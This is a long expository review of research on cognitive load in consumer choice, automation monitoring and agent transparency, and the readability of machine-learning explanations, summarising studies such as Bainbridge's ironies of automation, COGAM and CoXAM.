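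Three products in a message seem unlikely to have overloaded working memory. About two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who never started looking at the products, so they can't have been struggling to compare them. The researchers suggest that people expected to regret a wrong choice. People might also have expected the comparison to be tedious.

Natan (2025), in *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments*, found something like the jam result on a food-delivery platform. As the range grew, the platform attracted more new customers, but customers ordered less often. Looking only at new customers would therefore make a bigger range seem better. Ong (2021), in *Predicting choice-averse and choice-loving behaviors in a field experiment with actual shoppers*, raises the possibility that many shoppers buy things partly to find out what they like. If so, their purchases don't directly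 show how well they coped with the choice.

More options can make choosing harder without putting people off. In an online experiment, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025, *Let Me Think About It*) gave 2,248 people £2.50 to keep or donate. Those who saw more charities gave about 4p more, and those who could split their gift between several charities gave about 23p more than those limited to one. Choosing from the longer list felt more difficult and made people think more, and it raised both satisfaction and regret. But the difficulty did not explain how much people gave.

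By contrast, Hilmy and colleagues found that donors on an Indonesian website gave most when they saw 3 people in need, less with 8 and even less with 10. The site showed photographs and personal stories, while Yeganloo and colleagues used plain lists, so donors had more to take in about each recipient, as with the pencils and MP3 players. They may also have found it painful to choose between people.

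### Deciding with a number in mind

Economists have also studied load by keeping people's memory busy while they decide. Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, asked people to remember either a one-digit or an eight-digit number while they did arithmetic and made choices about money and snacks. People remembering eight digits did worse at arithmetic, avoided risk more and were more impatient for money. They were also slightly more likely to let an irrelevant number influence their answers (anchoring). They were no more impatient for goods and no more likely to choose an unhealthy snack. Much of the effect came from the people whose arithmetic suffered most.

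The usual explanation is that people decide either quickly and intuitively or slowly and deliberately, and that remembering digits interferes with the slow way. If so, the result on snacks is surprising, because resisting chocolate is a standard example of deliberate effort.

Later work casts doubt on some of these results. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022) repeated the first experiment as closely as they could. The digits again made people worse at arithmetic, but the overall effects on risk taking and impatience did not reappear. Dominiak and Duersch (2024) had people choose between pairs of prospects while doing a memory task. The task changed some choices with risky outcomes, but it didn't stop people from preferring more money to less, and it didn't affect how they felt about gambles with unknown odds.

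The effect of load on arithmetic is the most reliable result, as cognitive load theory would predict. Mental arithmetic requires people to hold intermediate results in working memory, and memorizing digits at the same time takes up that space. Choosing a safe £10 over a gamble may not require holding much. It is also unclear whether a change in risk taking makes a decision worse, since a more cautious choice is not right or wrong in the way an arithmetic answer is.

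These experiments are weak evidence that cluttered pages lead to bad decisions, though people sometimes cite them for that. Participants had to keep rehearsing digits that were unrelated to the choice or they would forget them, whereas someone reading a crowded page can look back at it, skip parts of it or take longer. Holding eight digits in mind also gives people a reason to hurry, which could itself change their choices. The digits take up a known amount of memory, but nobody knows how much a given page uses.

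Deck and Jahedi showed what can happen when people have less working memory available for a decision, but not that any particular display leaves them with too little. To test a display, researchers would have to vary the page as well as the number of digits people must remember. If a crowded page uses up working memory, remembering eight digits should worsen choices more when people use that page than when they use a simpler one with the same essential facts.

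## Cognitive load in monitoring and automation interfaces

A power station operator makes decisions throughout a shift, from readings that keep changing, while a shopper chooses a jam only once. Cognitive load theorists have mostly studied neither kind of decision, but they did study people learning to use software, and interface designers took up the theory from there. The more useful ideas for the operator's job come from human factors, where researchers were working on displays and workload before Sweller published his theory.

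### Learning a program without the computer

People often learn software with a manual open next to the keyboard. They read an instruction, look for the key, look at the screen to see what happened, and then find their place in the manual again, so they split their attention among three sources instead of two.

In their 1994 experiments, Sweller and Chandler tried teaching software without the computer. According to a course summary by TECFA, an educational technology unit at the University of Geneva, the first experiment had 20 trade apprentices learn a program for computer-aided design and manufacture. One group worked through the ordinary manual at the computer. The other studied a manual with pictures of the screen and keyboard, without using the computer. On tasks with many interacting elements, the apprentices who only read did much better, although they spent less time studying. They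 also did better in a practical test at the computer.

The second experiment, in which thirty seventh-graders learned to use a spreadsheet, added a third group that had both the new manual and the computer. On the complex tasks, this group did no better than pupils with the ordinary manual and the computer, and both groups did worse than pupils who had only read the new manual. The new manual was no longer an advantage when pupils also had to carry out each step. Sweller and Chandler attributed this to redundancy, because the screen and the pictures of the screen give a beginner the same information twice.

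With a word processor, where a beginner can learn most commands separately, all three groups did equally well. A fourth experiment used equipment for testing electrical appliances instead of a computer. On some tests, the apprentices who had only read about the equipment scored three to five times as high as the others.

Chandler and Sweller (1996), in *Cognitive load while learning a computer program*, compared the two kinds of instruction again with trainees at a Sydney company. The self-contained manual was far better for complex tasks but made no difference for simple ones. This time the trainees also did a secondary task, and the results supported cognitive load as the cause of the difference. The study is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than most layout experiments, which measured only learning.

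The groups in the 1994 experiments had about ten people each, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. The results also cover only a first lesson. Trainees who have read about a program still have to use it, and skills that depend on hand-eye coordination probably require practice from the start.

The computer scientist Sharon Oviatt argued in *Human-centered design meets cognitive load theory* (2006) that designers should begin with how people already work, so that the interface takes up less of their attention. In an experiment Oviatt described in *Quiet Interfaces that Help People Think*, 20 high-school students solved geometry problems with pencil and paper, a digital pen on paper, a pen tablet and a graphical tablet. Their performance got worse as the tools became less like pencil and paper, as cognitive load theory predicted.

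Familiarity could explain the whole ranking, though. The students had written on paper for about ten years, and students who had grown up with tablets might have produced a different order. This is consistent with the theory, because load depends on what a person already knows, but it means the experiment can't show that paper is a better interface in itself.

In 2010 Nina Hollender and colleagues reviewed how computing researchers had used the theory. They divided extraneous load into load from a lesson's design and load from operating the software. A student using a statistics program might struggle because the examples come in a bad order or because the menus are confusing, and the usual rules of usability address only the menus. They also found that computing researchers had paid less attention to germane load, and noted that a designer of learning software may sometimes want to increase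 load. In *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen gives similar advice to designers of ordinary products. Comparing 12 retirement funds is hard however good the table is, so he tells designers to decide where users should direct their effort rather than simply minimise it.

### Putting together what people must combine

An operator usually does several things at once, such as watching one process, adjusting another and answering a radio. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who worked on aviation, proposed in the 1980s that people have several partly separate pools of mental capacity. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same pool. In his multiple resource theory, tasks can differ in four ways:

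- They may require perceiving and thinking, or responding.
- They may involve words or spatial relations.
- They may use the eyes or the ears.
- Visual tasks may need sharp central vision, as in reading, or peripheral vision, as in keeping a car in its lane.

A driver who reads a text message has to look away from the road. If the phone reads the message aloud, the driver can keep watching the road, and the words interfere less with steering. But a demanding conversation can still slow a driver's reactions, because driving and talking both require thought. Wickens's multiple resource theory, which was meant to predict how well a person can do two tasks at once, assumes that seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources. Cognitive load theorists make a similar assumption to explain why speech can help someone study a diagram.

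In their proximity compatibility principle (1995), Wickens and Melody Carswell recommend that designers place readings close together if people have to combine them for a single job. Close can mean side by side, in the same colour, or as parts of one shape. Grouping readings this way is similar to Sweller's remedy for split attention. If people have to read one value by itself, designers should keep it distinct, because a combined display can make a single number harder to pick out.

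Around 1990, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, in which the screen shows the physical rules that govern a process so that an operator can see when something breaks them. Vicente tested the idea with a simulated system of two water reservoirs. People diagnosed faults better when the screen showed these rules as well as the state of the equipment.

A single water tank is enough to show how this works. Suppose 12 litres a minute flow in and 9 flow out. Ten minutes ago the tank held 400 litres, and now it holds 410. An operator with a separate gauge for each value could find out whether anything is wrong like this:

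| Step | What the operator has in mind | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net flow | Earlier level (400), inflow (12), outflow (9) | 3 litres a minute |
| Expected rise | Earlier level (400), net flow (3), time (10 minutes) | 30 litres |
| Actual rise | Expected rise (30), earlier level (400), present level (410) | 10 litres |
| Comparison | Expected rise (30), actual rise (10) | 20 litres missing |

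By this count the operator never holds more than three readings at once, so checking one tank wouldn't overload anybody. But the check takes four steps, and the operator must remember the earlier level and have some reason to suspect a problem. With a dozen tanks, hardly anyone would do this every few minutes.

An integrated display could show a picture of the tank with one line at the actual level, 410, and another at the level the flows imply, 430. The operator would see the gap between the lines. The second line is calculated from the rule that water can't vanish, so the operator no longer has to keep that rule in mind.

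The operator can't tell from the gap alone whether the tank is leaking or a flow meter is faulty. To find out, they need the individual readings, perhaps to compare one meter with another further along the pipe. A good screen would therefore keep those readings visible next to the picture.

### Why an easier job can leave an operator worse off

Suppose an automatic valve holds a tank at 400 litres. When 9 litres a minute flow out, it lets 9 in. If a leak of 2 litres a minute starts, the valve opens further to let in 11, and the level doesn't move. Someone who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the leak grows too large for the valve to make up for, and then has to deal with a big leak at short notice.

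Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people control industrial plants, warned about this kind of camouflage in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). By an irony she meant a result opposite to what people expected. Designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

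Automation makes operators worse at taking over manual control. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output makes few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a once-skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

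Knowledge of the process fades in the same way. In cognitive load theory's terms, an operator needs schemas to see forty readings as one familiar situation. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, and that classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack them.

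Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up before taking control. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They were building up predictions and decisions they would need later, not a list of readings. Someone who has to take over suddenly has not done this, so their working memory lacks the information they need even though it has room for it.

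Less load isn't always better for an operator, mainly because an operator with little to do lacks practice and an up-to-date picture of the plant, even when alert. Boredom is another reason. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026), performance tends to be best at moderate workload, because people with too little to do lose concentration and make mistakes, as overloaded people do. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 that found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

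Some obvious remedies don't make human monitoring of automation reliable. Alarms can detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can require operators to write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person can't check those decisions as they happen, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

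She recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

Five years before Sweller's 1988 paper, Bainbridge also advised that operators shouldn't have to move between screens for information that belongs to one decision. But she worried that an operator may learn little about a process from a display that takes no effort to read, because research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have to think about what it means. For example, someone who only looks for the gap on the integrated tank display may never learn how the flows determine the level, and will be lost when a flow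 meter breaks.

Bainbridge labelled this idea as speculation. It resembles the distinction between making a lesson easy and getting someone to learn from it. A display that makes an operator's decisions easier now could make them harder a year later, and an hour-long experiment wouldn't reveal that.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that rely on technology and concluded that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the idea to their own profession. They argue that the remedies human-factors engineers rely on, which are training, procedures, design and automation, can also make the original problem worse.

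### How much worse people do when automation fails

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the trade-off in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages at which a machine can take over. In the tank example, it could collect the readings, work out that there is a leak, recommend closing a valve, or close it. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage or took over a later one.

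Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results to see whether results got better or worse as automation increased. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly, −1 when they are exactly opposite, and 0 when there is no relation.

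| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. More automation improved people's routine work, but it reduced their situation awareness and made them worse at doing the job by hand when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the further it falls.

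Automation did not consistently reduce operators' workload. Six of the 12 experiments found that more automation clearly lowered reported workload, but four found no relation and two found a clear increase. Supervising a machine also takes work. Bainbridge described a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

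The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from analysing the situation to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. An operator who has to decide how to respond to a reported leak stays in practice at choosing, but can agree without thinking if the machine also recommends which valve to use.

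The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, since at most four of those six experiments included a breakdown. The rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, so an airline can't use them to estimate how many more errors to expect. Most of the studies used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in highly complex systems at all, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can work out from their parts.

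Even so, the direction fits Bainbridge's argument. A 2014 review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, suggests that the loss of awareness depends partly on what people do with the capacity that automation frees. It found that people using either system became less aware of the road than ordinary drivers if they turned to other tasks. Adaptive cruise control manages only the speed, so the driver still has to look at the road, whereas highly automated driving lets the driver look elsewhere.

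In partly automated cars, where the driver is supposed to keep watching, some earlier studies found suboptimal workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025).

### Showing what an agent is doing

If operators do badly because they have lost track, a display could help them keep track. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays had reduced the effect in their 18 experiments, but they had too few studies to rule it out. Other researchers have tested the idea directly, calling it transparency.

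Many of them use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It applies to an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal with some independence, and has three levels of information:

1. What the agent is doing, including its goals and current state.
2. Why it is doing it.
3. What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

An agent looking after the tank might show that it is closing valve 3, that the reason is 20 missing litres, and that it predicts the tank's level will recover in half an hour if it has located the leak correctly. Each of these details gives the operator more to read, so a simple count of elements would suggest that each one adds load.

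Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested how an agent's transparency affected people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended a first and a second plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. As transparency increased, people performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or decision time.

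The tank example suggests why extra information needn't add load. An operator judging a plan has to know what it is based on, and if the agent shows its reasons, the operator doesn't have to recall them or search other screens. The review *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* gives the example of a robot that saves people from guessing by reporting the cause of an obstruction on the road, but also warns that long descriptions and busy animations can increase load.

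van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields such as defence, aviation and nuclear power. Workload rose in only two of them. In one, people looked at the display for longer. In the other, people gave higher ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, mainly on its scale for physical demand, apparently because they had more text to read. The remaining experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

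Situation awareness improved in some of the nine experiments that measured it and stayed the same in others. When people had to accept or reject an agent's proposals, three experiments found more accurate decisions with more transparency, others found no difference, and none found less accurate ones. The results were less clear when people only watched an agent, the situation that worried Bainbridge most.

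Skraaning and Jamieson ran the most realistic test, using licensed nuclear operators, and the results depended on where the information was displayed. When information about the automation appeared next to the equipment it controlled, operators reported less workload, responded faster and detected more problems. In a third experiment, operators had separate screens showing what a plant-wide agent was doing. Their workload and awareness didn't change, and they detected fewer problems.

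van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the extra screens drew their attention. This is what the proximity compatibility principle would predict, though the third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the position of the information may not be the whole reason.

Other reviews are more cautious. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, at the University of Toronto, combined ten studies statistically and couldn't conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Much probably depends on the task and the quality of the design. In a later experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, 34 professional navigators had to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water.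 Testing professionals matters because 12 of the 17 experiments in the review used people with no expertise in the field. The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, on the same kind of system, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload.

### Accurate use and agreement

A display can improve an operator's overall accuracy while also leading the operator to accept more bad recommendations. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. An operator accepts 60 of the good ones and rejects 15 of the bad ones, making 75 correct decisions. With a more transparent display, the operator accepts 72 good ones but rejects only 12 bad ones. Correct decisions rise to 84, but the operator now accepts 13 bad recommendations instead of 10. If accepting a bad plan means losing a vehicle and rejecting a good one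 means losing a few minutes, the more transparent display may lead to worse results.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites two studies in which more transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad, but mainly by getting them to accept more good advice. In a third study, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people given more transparent advice rejected fewer of the wrong recommendations and were worse at telling good advice from bad. Accepting a system's wrong advice is called overreliance. It may have happened here because people took the presence of reasons as a sign that the advice was sound, without examining them.

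The 2024 experiment had better results. In each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject an agent's choice between two vehicles, and the agent was right three times out of four. With high transparency, the students saw how the agent had worked out each vehicle's speed, fuel use and visibility, and they used its advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

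The researchers also showed half the students whether the agent was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels didn't help overall. When confidence was low, students rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice, and they took longer and found the work harder. The low-confidence label made them more suspicious in general but didn't help them find the actual mistake.

When one recommendation in four is wrong, or three in eight as in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people stay alert. Real automation that failed so often would never go into service. The danger Bainbridge described comes from systems that work reliably for months, which a session of 200 quick decisions can't reproduce. Transparency may help people who already check the recommendations without giving others a reason to start checking.

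### Supervising AI agents

Software agents now do office work and programming while a person monitors them, which is the division of labour Bainbridge wrote about. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* makes this connection and argues, from experience and analogy rather than a study, that her observations still apply. Those about skill seem to transfer easily, since a programmer who only approves an agent's code gets less practice at writing code and may not know the program well when something breaks.

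Supervising several agents at once could be harder still, since someone overseeing ten might have to recall what each one was doing whenever one needed an answer.

The experiments on vehicles are a less reliable guide to how much transparency would help. Their participants could check a plan against a few numbers in under 25 seconds. An agent that has rewritten part of a program may have made hundreds of connected changes, and a summary of its reasons doesn't show whether the code works. Bainbridge thought that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. A company that bought the agents for their speed would then lose much of the benefit.

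## The cognitive load of explanations of machine-learning outputs

Many automated decisions come from a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict the outcomes of new ones. A bank might train one on old loans and use it to predict which applicants will repay. The model's calculation can be too complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers in explainable AI develop model explanations, which are meant to show users in simpler terms why a model gave a particular output.

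The agents in the transparency experiments reported a few facts about their plans. An explanation of a model's output describes a calculation, and the reader usually has to do part of it, such as adding up scores, to use the explanation. That takes working memory, and since about 2018 computer scientists have tried to measure how much.

### Four ways to explain a refused loan

Suppose an applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has missed one payment, and a bank's model refuses the loan. Here are four common kinds of explanation, with a rough count of what the reader has to hold in mind at any one moment:

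| Kind | Example | Items in mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature weights | Income +3, debt −3, missed payment −2, total −2, so refuse | Total so far, next score (2) |
| Rules or a decision tree | Debt over £10,000? Yes. Any missed payments? Yes. Refuse. | Current question, applicant's figure (2) |
| A curve for each feature | The applicant's place on the income, debt and payment curves gives +3, −3 and −2 | Applicant's figure, height of the curve, total so far (3) |
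| Similar past cases | Someone who earned £31,000, owed £11,500 and missed one payment did not repay | One figure for each person, how well they match so far (3) |

The scores in the first row come from weights that are the same for everyone: +1 for every £10,000 of income, −1 for every £4,000 of debt and −2 for every missed payment. A total below zero means a refusal. Most powerful models don't calculate their outputs this way, so methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate the scores, which researchers call attributions. LIME fits a simple weighted formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to this one. SHAP takes the difference between this prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features.

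The curves come from a generalised additive model (GAM), which scores each feature separately and adds the scores. Unlike a single weight, a curve can show that extra income stops helping above a certain level.

None of the four kinds of explanation would overload a reader who has it in view. Twelve features take longer to read than three, but the reader can add each score to the total and then forget it. The kinds differ more when the reader wants to use the explanation for something else. If the applicant asks whether paying off £4,000 would have been enough, a clerk with the weights can work out that the total would rise from −2 to −1, so the application would still be refused. A clerk with the tree has to follow a branch they haven't read yet, and a clerk with the similar case can't answer the question.

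### COGAM

Designers usually keep an explanation simple by limiting the number of features in it. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to limit the cognitive load itself. Their algorithm, also called COGAM (Cognitive-GAM), replaces some of the curves in a generalized additive model (GAM) with bars and removes others.

It begins by counting what the researchers call visual chunks. A curve has one chunk, plus another for every point where it turns from rising to falling or back. A curve that rises with age until 50 and then falls has two chunks, while an income curve that only rises has one, however much it bends. A feature with a straight-line effect can appear as a line graph or as a bar, and each of these has its own weight in the total:

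load = chunks in the curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

To find α and β, the researchers asked 305 people each to study one of 27 charts, with 4, 8 or 12 features and different proportions of curves. People knew they would have to answer questions from memory after the chart disappeared. The researchers recorded how long each person studied the chart and fitted a formula for the logarithm of that time. If the logarithm is natural, each extra chunk of curve added about 4% to the time, each bar about 5%, and each straight-line graph about 7%.

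The formula is only roughly calibrated. It explained only about a third of the variation, even though it also took account of people's age and how much they remembered. Most of the curves had a similar number of turns, so the researchers couldn't properly separate the effect of an extra turn from that of an extra curve. In the original fit, charts with more turns but the same number of curves took slightly less time.

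The published weights, 1.83 for α and 0.686 for β, also seem to contain a mistake. α compares a straight-line graph with a chunk of curve, as the formula requires, but β seems to compare a bar with a straight-line graph. On the same basis as α, β would be about 1.2. A designer who used the published weights would therefore treat a bar as easier to read than a chunk of curve, when the times suggest it is slightly harder.

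Once it can measure load, COGAM looks for simpler models. It removes the least predictive features, replaces nearly straight curves with straight lines, and refits the model each time with a penalty for wiggly curves. This gives the designer a range of models that differ in load and accuracy. On two of the four datasets tested, some versions were as accurate as the full set of curves and imposed no more load than a short list of weights. On another, reducing the load also reduced the accuracy.

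In the main experiment, participants studied an explanation of a model that predicts Boston house prices. One group saw weights as bars, another saw full curves, and the third saw a COGAM chart that the researchers had picked as a good compromise. Participants drew the relationships from memory and matched shapes to feature names. They then got the chart back and answered questions about how changing one factor would affect the price.

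| Measure | Weights | COGAM | Full curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent studying the chart | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Drawing the chart from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| Matching shapes to names | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Self-rated mental effort | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Error when predicting a change in price | Largest | Middle | Smallest |

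Only 398 of the 1,858 people who tried to take part passed a chart-reading test, so the results apply to people who are good with charts. The three groups in the analysis add up to 381. The average effort rating was 5.77 out of 7, and Abdul and colleagues suggest that everyone found the task so demanding that the scale couldn't show a difference. The paper also gives contradictory accounts of which chart people found easiest to understand, so that measure is best ignored.

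Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with a lower load help people form more accurate mental models. That fits the drawings but not the questions about prices, where the group with the lowest-load chart did worst even though they could look at it. Answering from a curve means reading two heights and subtracting, while answering from a bar means multiplying a weight by the change and keeping track of the sign. One participant complained of "doing a large portion of the math" with the bars. COGAM measures load by counting the marks on the page, so it leaves out this arithmetic.

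In NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* (2020), Brian Lim, who worked on COGAM, compares visual chunks to the groups of digits in a telephone number. But a chunk in Miller's sense depends on what a person knows, whereas a chunk of curve counts the same for everybody, even a loan officer who has seen a hundred income curves of the same shape.

### Longer rules, X-rays and wiggly curves

Other researchers have varied one property of an explanation at a time and measured how well people coped. The earliest of these studies tested explanations made of rules. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the number and length of the rules, how often a term was repeated, and whether a combination of conditions had a name. In the loan example, a designer could define "heavy borrower" as someone with debts over £10,000 and more than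 two credit cards, and use that name in the rules.

The researchers expected a name to save time, because it would replace a long clause. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues' *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), the forerunner of this work, had found that people took longer when the explanation named new concepts, and liked it less. This fits cognitive load theory. A name works as a single element only if the reader already has a schema for it. Otherwise they have to look up the definition and come back, as with a diagram whose labels are on another page.

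In the 2018 experiments, adding lines to an explanation slowed people most, while repeating terms slowed them only a little. None of the changes had much effect on accuracy. Participants had the rules in front of them, so they could take more time when the task got harder. An explanation can therefore be demanding without causing errors, at least when readers have enough time.

In Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, the participants had more at stake, at least in imagination. Herm recruited 271 prospective physicians and used the answers of 246. They looked at chest X-rays and decided whether each patient had Covid-19, once without an explanation and once with each of five kinds. After each decision they rated their mental effort from 1 to 7:

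| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Average time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 |
| What change to the image would alter the output | 5 | 65% | 50 |
| Similar images with the same output | 4 | 68% | 60 |
| Why the model did not give the other output | 3 | 81% | 39 |
| Why the model gave this output | 2 | 87% | 35 |

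Every kind of explanation reduced effort, and explanations about the image itself reduced it most. But 49% is what people would get by guessing, so the students were comparing the explanations with having no idea of the answer. Each kind of explanation also had only two X-rays of its own, one from an infected patient and one from a healthy one. A physician checked that the tasks were equally hard, but with so few images, an easy X-ray could still make its explanation seem more helpful than it was.

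Herm also reports that lower effort went with better performance, with a correlation of −0.86. This is much stronger than one would expect from individual answers, and the published significance level is exactly what seven data points would give, one for each level of the effort scale. If the correlation was calculated from those seven points, it compares the success rates at each effort rating and doesn't show how closely effort and success were related for individual students. A student who can work out the answer will also find the task easy, so it isn't clear that low effort caused the success.

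For curves, the most detailed study is by Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*. They showed 57 people a selection of 144 curves from real GAMs, without labels or context, and asked them to rate the mental effort on Paas's nine-point scale. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning the peaks and troughs in the curve:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

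A curve with 4 kinks gets a predicted rating of 3.9, one with 6 gets 4.4, and one with 50 gets 7.1. Because of the logarithm, going from one kink to two adds about 0.56 to the predicted rating, while going from 11 to 12 adds only 0.11.

This formula explains 86.4% of the variation between the average ratings of different curves. At least 12 people rated each curve, and averaging their ratings removes most of the differences between people, which matter a lot in cognitive load theory. Kruschel and colleagues present kinks as a better measure than visual chunks, which explained 85.7%. But the two measures are almost the same, since COGAM defines the number of chunks in a curve as the number of kinks plus one.

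Participants also judged curves that had no meaning. Someone who reads a jagged income curve in a real loan model may see only that the score rises with income and ignore the rest as noise. However, Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which more people made mistakes when reading values from the curves with higher predicted ratings. This is better evidence that the ratings matter, though it still concerns one curve at a time.

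Recent studies still rely heavily on ratings. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with a program that uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Their ratings of mental demand and effort fell when they got explanations, and the format made little difference. When the explanations were rules, mental demand fell from 64 to 59 out of 100. The same people gave ratings with and without explanations, so some of the fall could be due to practice.

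*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that people felt less cognitive load when the AI was highly confident. When the AI was right, explanations of what would have to change to get a different output also lowered load. These explanations presumably contain about as much information whether the AI is right or wrong, so the load ratings may partly reflect whether the AI's advice made sense to people, not just how much they had to process.

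### Simulating people who read explanations

Two papers from 2026 simulate readers on a computer to try to find out how people use an explanation, which ratings and times don't show. For the first, *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while they used weights or a decision tree to predict a model's output, or to alter it by changing one feature. The students used seven strategies. With weights, some did rough arithmetic and others just noted which features were high and whether those counted for or against. With a tree, they followed the questions from the top. When they had to change the output, some repeated a change they had made before.

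The researchers built these strategies into a simulation called CoXAM. It stores what it has read as separate records, and it retrieves a record more easily if it has used it often or recently. It chooses a strategy by weighing the chance of a right answer against the time it takes:

value = chance of being right − γ × expected time

γ stands for how much a person minds spending time. The simulation counts one second for reading each item and two seconds for each sum, so a person with a high γ will look at fewer features or use a faster method.

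The way CoXAM stores the two kinds of explanation resembles element interactivity, although the researchers don't use the term. Each weight is one record, which the simulated reader can find from the feature's name. If they forget the weight for debt, they can still use the one for income. A question in a tree needs several records, for the feature, the threshold, and the question that follows each answer. A reader who forgets one question can't get to the ones below it.

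The researchers then tested 340 people on data about wine quality and mushrooms. People given a tree of rules predicted the model's output better when they could see the tree than when they had to remember it (79% against 64% for mushrooms, and 75% against 64% for wine). For people given weights, taking the explanation away made no significant difference. This is what you would expect if weights are like a vocabulary list and a tree is more like an equation.

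Neither weights nor rules were better overall. For wine, people did better with weights than with rules when they had to rely on memory (72% against 64%). For mushrooms, they did better with rules on the screen (79% against 66%), perhaps because the mushroom tree was smaller and weights described the data less well. Changing the output was harder than predicting it, and with wine people succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules.

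The size of the explanation made no significant difference. People saw either three or six weights, or a tree with either two or three levels of questions. The result for weights is easy to explain with cognitive load theory, because each weight makes sense without the others. The result for trees is a bit more surprising, but the larger tree had only one more question on each path.

CoXAM's predictions closely matched the average scores, to within about two percentage points when people had to predict the output. But the researchers had adjusted its settings to fit each participant's answers, so the match shows that the simulation can describe these people, but not that it could predict how others would do.

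*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, compared attributions, the kind of scores that SHAP and LIME produce, with importance scores. Attributions have a plus or minus sign, while importance scores show only how strongly each feature supported the model's output. In the loan example, the importance scores would be 3 for debt, 2 for the missed payment and 0 for income, which counted against a refusal. The study had 335 participants, and each explanation covered five features.

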